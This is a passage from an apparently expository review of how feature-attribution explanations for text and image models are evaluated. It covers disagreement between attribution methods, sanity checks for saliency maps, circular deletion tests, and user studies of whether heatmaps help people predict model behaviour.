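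Rank agreement overstates the conflict between methods. If one method moves the eleventh word to the top and leaves the others in order, every word in the top 11 changes position, so rank agreement falls to 0 although both lists contain the same words. Feature agreement understates the conflict, because even two random rankings of 44 words share, on average, a quarter of their top 11 and half of their top 22. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (2023) found that setting $k$ from the scores, rather than fixing it in advance, reduced the disagreement, particularly for integrated gradients and gradient × input. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) compares phrases, treating a run of neighbouring high-scoring words as one signal. This seems sensible, since it hardly matters to a reader whether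 a method highlights "truly" or "dreadful" in "truly dreadful".

Attribution methods can disagree without either being wrong, because methods such as leave-one-out and Shapley values define importance differently. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* argues that a disagreement is informative only if the methods share a target, a baseline and a way of altering the input. By that standard, a disagreement between a plain gradient and KernelSHAP shows very little.

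Agreement between attribution methods is weak evidence that their scores are right. Methods can agree because they compute nearly the same thing, and *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) shows that developers can train a model so that different methods agree about it more.

Practitioners have no settled way to resolve these conflicts. When Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations, the participants picked KernelSHAP in 66.7% of the disagreements that included it, and gradient × input in only 7.0%. They most often chose a method because of its theory or publication date (33%) or because its explanation better matched their intuition (32%), which is a preference for plausibility. Of the 14 participants who had encountered disagreements in their own work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no way to decide, and only two suggested measuring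 faithfulness.

Token rankings can also change when a model's weights change slightly. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) made ten variants of a language model by adding small random changes to its weights, then compared how attention ranked the tokens of a sentence in each. The average rank correlation was 0.637, and "extremely" ranked above "poor" in about half of the variants. Both words carry much the same evidence, so the variants can divide the credit differently. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) concludes from this kind of multiplicity that even a faithful explanation can be arbitrary. That is a serious objection to using the scores to learn about language or sentiment in general, but it matters less to a developer debugging one particular model.

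*Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?* (2026) compared two explanations that a model wrote for the same decision about whether two records match. One scored the features, and the other proposed an edit that would reverse the decision. ChatGPT-5 and Llama-3.1 often proposed edits to features they had scored low, while Claude-4.6 was more consistent. Because the models wrote these explanations themselves, the results don't show how often computed scores disagree on the same models.

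### Heatmaps of an untrained model

Since agreement between methods can't settle which one to trust, researchers can instead look for methods that are clearly wrong. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, proposed two tests for image classifiers. One replaces the model's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the heatmaps before and after. The other trains a second model on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, and compares its heatmaps with those of a model trained on the true labels. If a heatmap stays the same in either test, it can't reflect what the model learned.

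Plain gradients passed the test, but guided backpropagation, which sets negative slopes to zero on the way back through the network, failed badly. Its heatmaps didn't change even when all the weights were random, and they looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp transitions in an image without using a trained model.

When Adebayo and colleagues randomized the weights in several blocks of a network, the outline of a bird was still visible in the heatmaps from gradient × input and integrated gradients. The rank correlation with the original heatmaps stayed high if they ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to zero almost immediately if they included the signs. This difference arises because both methods multiply by the input. In an image of a white digit on a black background, the black pixels are 0, so they score 0 whatever the gradient is.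 Random gradients give the white pixels random scores, but a heatmap of their absolute values still shows the digit.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) later found that the outcome also depends on the task. When models were trained on images containing two objects, only one of which determined the label, their heatmaps highlighted the correct object and differed from those of a random model. Both guided backpropagation and the plain gradient passed this version of the test. If an image contains a single object, any reasonable heatmap will probably highlight it, so a sound method can fail the original test because the image is too easy.

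The two tests can rule out a method for a given task, but passing them doesn't show that the method is faithful. A program that ignored the model and drew new random scores every time would pass both, because its heatmaps would never match.

Researchers who have repeated the weight randomisation test on transformers were mostly testing their own methods. *Interpreting BERT-based Text Similarity via Activation and Saliency Maps* (2022) reports that its method for explaining why BERT considers two texts similar passes the test. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports low similarity between heatmaps before and after randomisation for its own image transformer. A user cannot tell from either result which of the standard methods to trust on a current language model.

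### Removal scores and removal tests

Deletion tests have a different weakness, which is that they can reward a method for resembling the test. Suppose two people explain why a classifier likes "The film was not bad". Both use leave-one-out, but one deletes each word and the other replaces it with a mask token. With these invented effects on the logit, they choose different words:

| | Deleted | Masked |
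|---|---|---|
| Drop without "not" | 6 | 2 |
| Drop without "bad" | 3 | 4 |

The deletion method ranks "not" first and the masking method ranks "bad" first. The deletion method scores higher, 6 to 3, on a faithfulness test that deletes the top word, while the masking method scores higher, 4 to 2, on a test that masks it. Each test favors the method that removes words the same way, and neither result shows which word the model relied on when it processed the complete sentence.

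The argument is circular because the test repeats the measurement that produced the scores, including its errors. If mask tokens disrupt the model's predictions more in some positions than in others, a masking method will give high scores to the words in those positions, and a masking test will confirm those scores. Zero embeddings raise the same problem in the dispute over Soft-NC and Soft-NS. A test that alters the text in a different way is more independent, and tests with known evidence measure the scores' accuracy without altering the text.

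*Local Additive Feature Attribution* recommends that methods alter the input in the same way, so that their disagreements are meaningful. But if the test used to evaluate them also alters the input that way, the comparison may show only which method best estimates the effect of that alteration. This is still useful to know when the methods are meant to approximate leave-one-out with less compute, as in AttriBoT's experiments.

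There is also good reason to match the attribution method to the evaluation test when the user wants to know the effect of an alteration. A developer who is deciding which retrieved articles to drop from a prompt will really delete them, so the shortened prompt is an ordinary input that the system will have to handle. Leave-one-out measures the effect of that deletion directly, and it would be odd to mark it down for doing well on a deletion test. The same is true for an auditor who replaces one applicant's name with another. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* defines its task in a similar way, as finding the parts of the input that influence a model to generate a particular sequence.

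The defence only works when the alteration could happen in normal use. Users don't send a chatbot prompts with 30% of the embeddings set to zero, so we need a further argument to connect a good score on that test to the model's normal behaviour.

### Whether the scores help people

A more practical test, called simulatability, is whether people who see the scores can predict what a model will do. It needs a control group that doesn't see the scores, because anyone can guess the label of most film reviews by reading them.

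In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) ran such tests with five explanation methods on text and tabular data. They found clear benefits in very few cases. LIME helped people predict a model of tabular data, and a method that shows similar examples helped them predict how a model would respond to a changed input. People's ratings of the explanations didn't predict how much the explanations helped, so asking users whether they like a heatmap is a poor substitute for this kind of experiment. The small gain in Yin and Neubig's user study is consistent with these limited benefits.

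In *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021) set a harder task. Participants studied a model that distinguishes genuine hotel reviews from fake ones, then edited new reviews to lower the model's confidence. Seeing the weight of each word helped when the model was a simple linear one. For BERT, popular attributions of individual predictions helped no more than seeing no explanation, but a list of word weights from a linear model trained to imitate BERT did help. This is probably because the list applies to every review, while a heatmap describes one review and leaves people to work out the general pattern. If so, developers who want to anticipate a model's behaviour should combine scores from many inputs.

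People also struggle to notice when an explanation is false. Schneider, Meske and Vlachos (2020), in *Deceptive AI Explanations*, altered a text classifier's heatmaps and showed them to some of their 200 participants, who were fooled. Machine-learning detectors caught even minor alterations more than 80% of the time, but only when they had enough knowledge of the subject.

Experts can also read the same genuine scores differently. In Tan and colleagues' study of language model failures, two annotators independently judged what the attributions showed about each case. On 21 failures to follow instructions, they initially agreed 71.4% of the time. After they discussed the categories, agreement rose to 88.2% in the final round. Much of the initial disagreement evidently came from the categories, which a developer working alone cannot discuss with anyone.

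Recent studies of prediction have shifted to explanations that the model writes itself. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), for example, tests both people and language models as predictors. Replacing people with a language model makes these experiments much cheaper, but *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that the language model can bypass the explanation. A capable model can often solve the task alone, and its answer will match the original model's whenever both are right. An experiment could therefore report highly accurate predictions even if the predictor never used the heatmap it was given.
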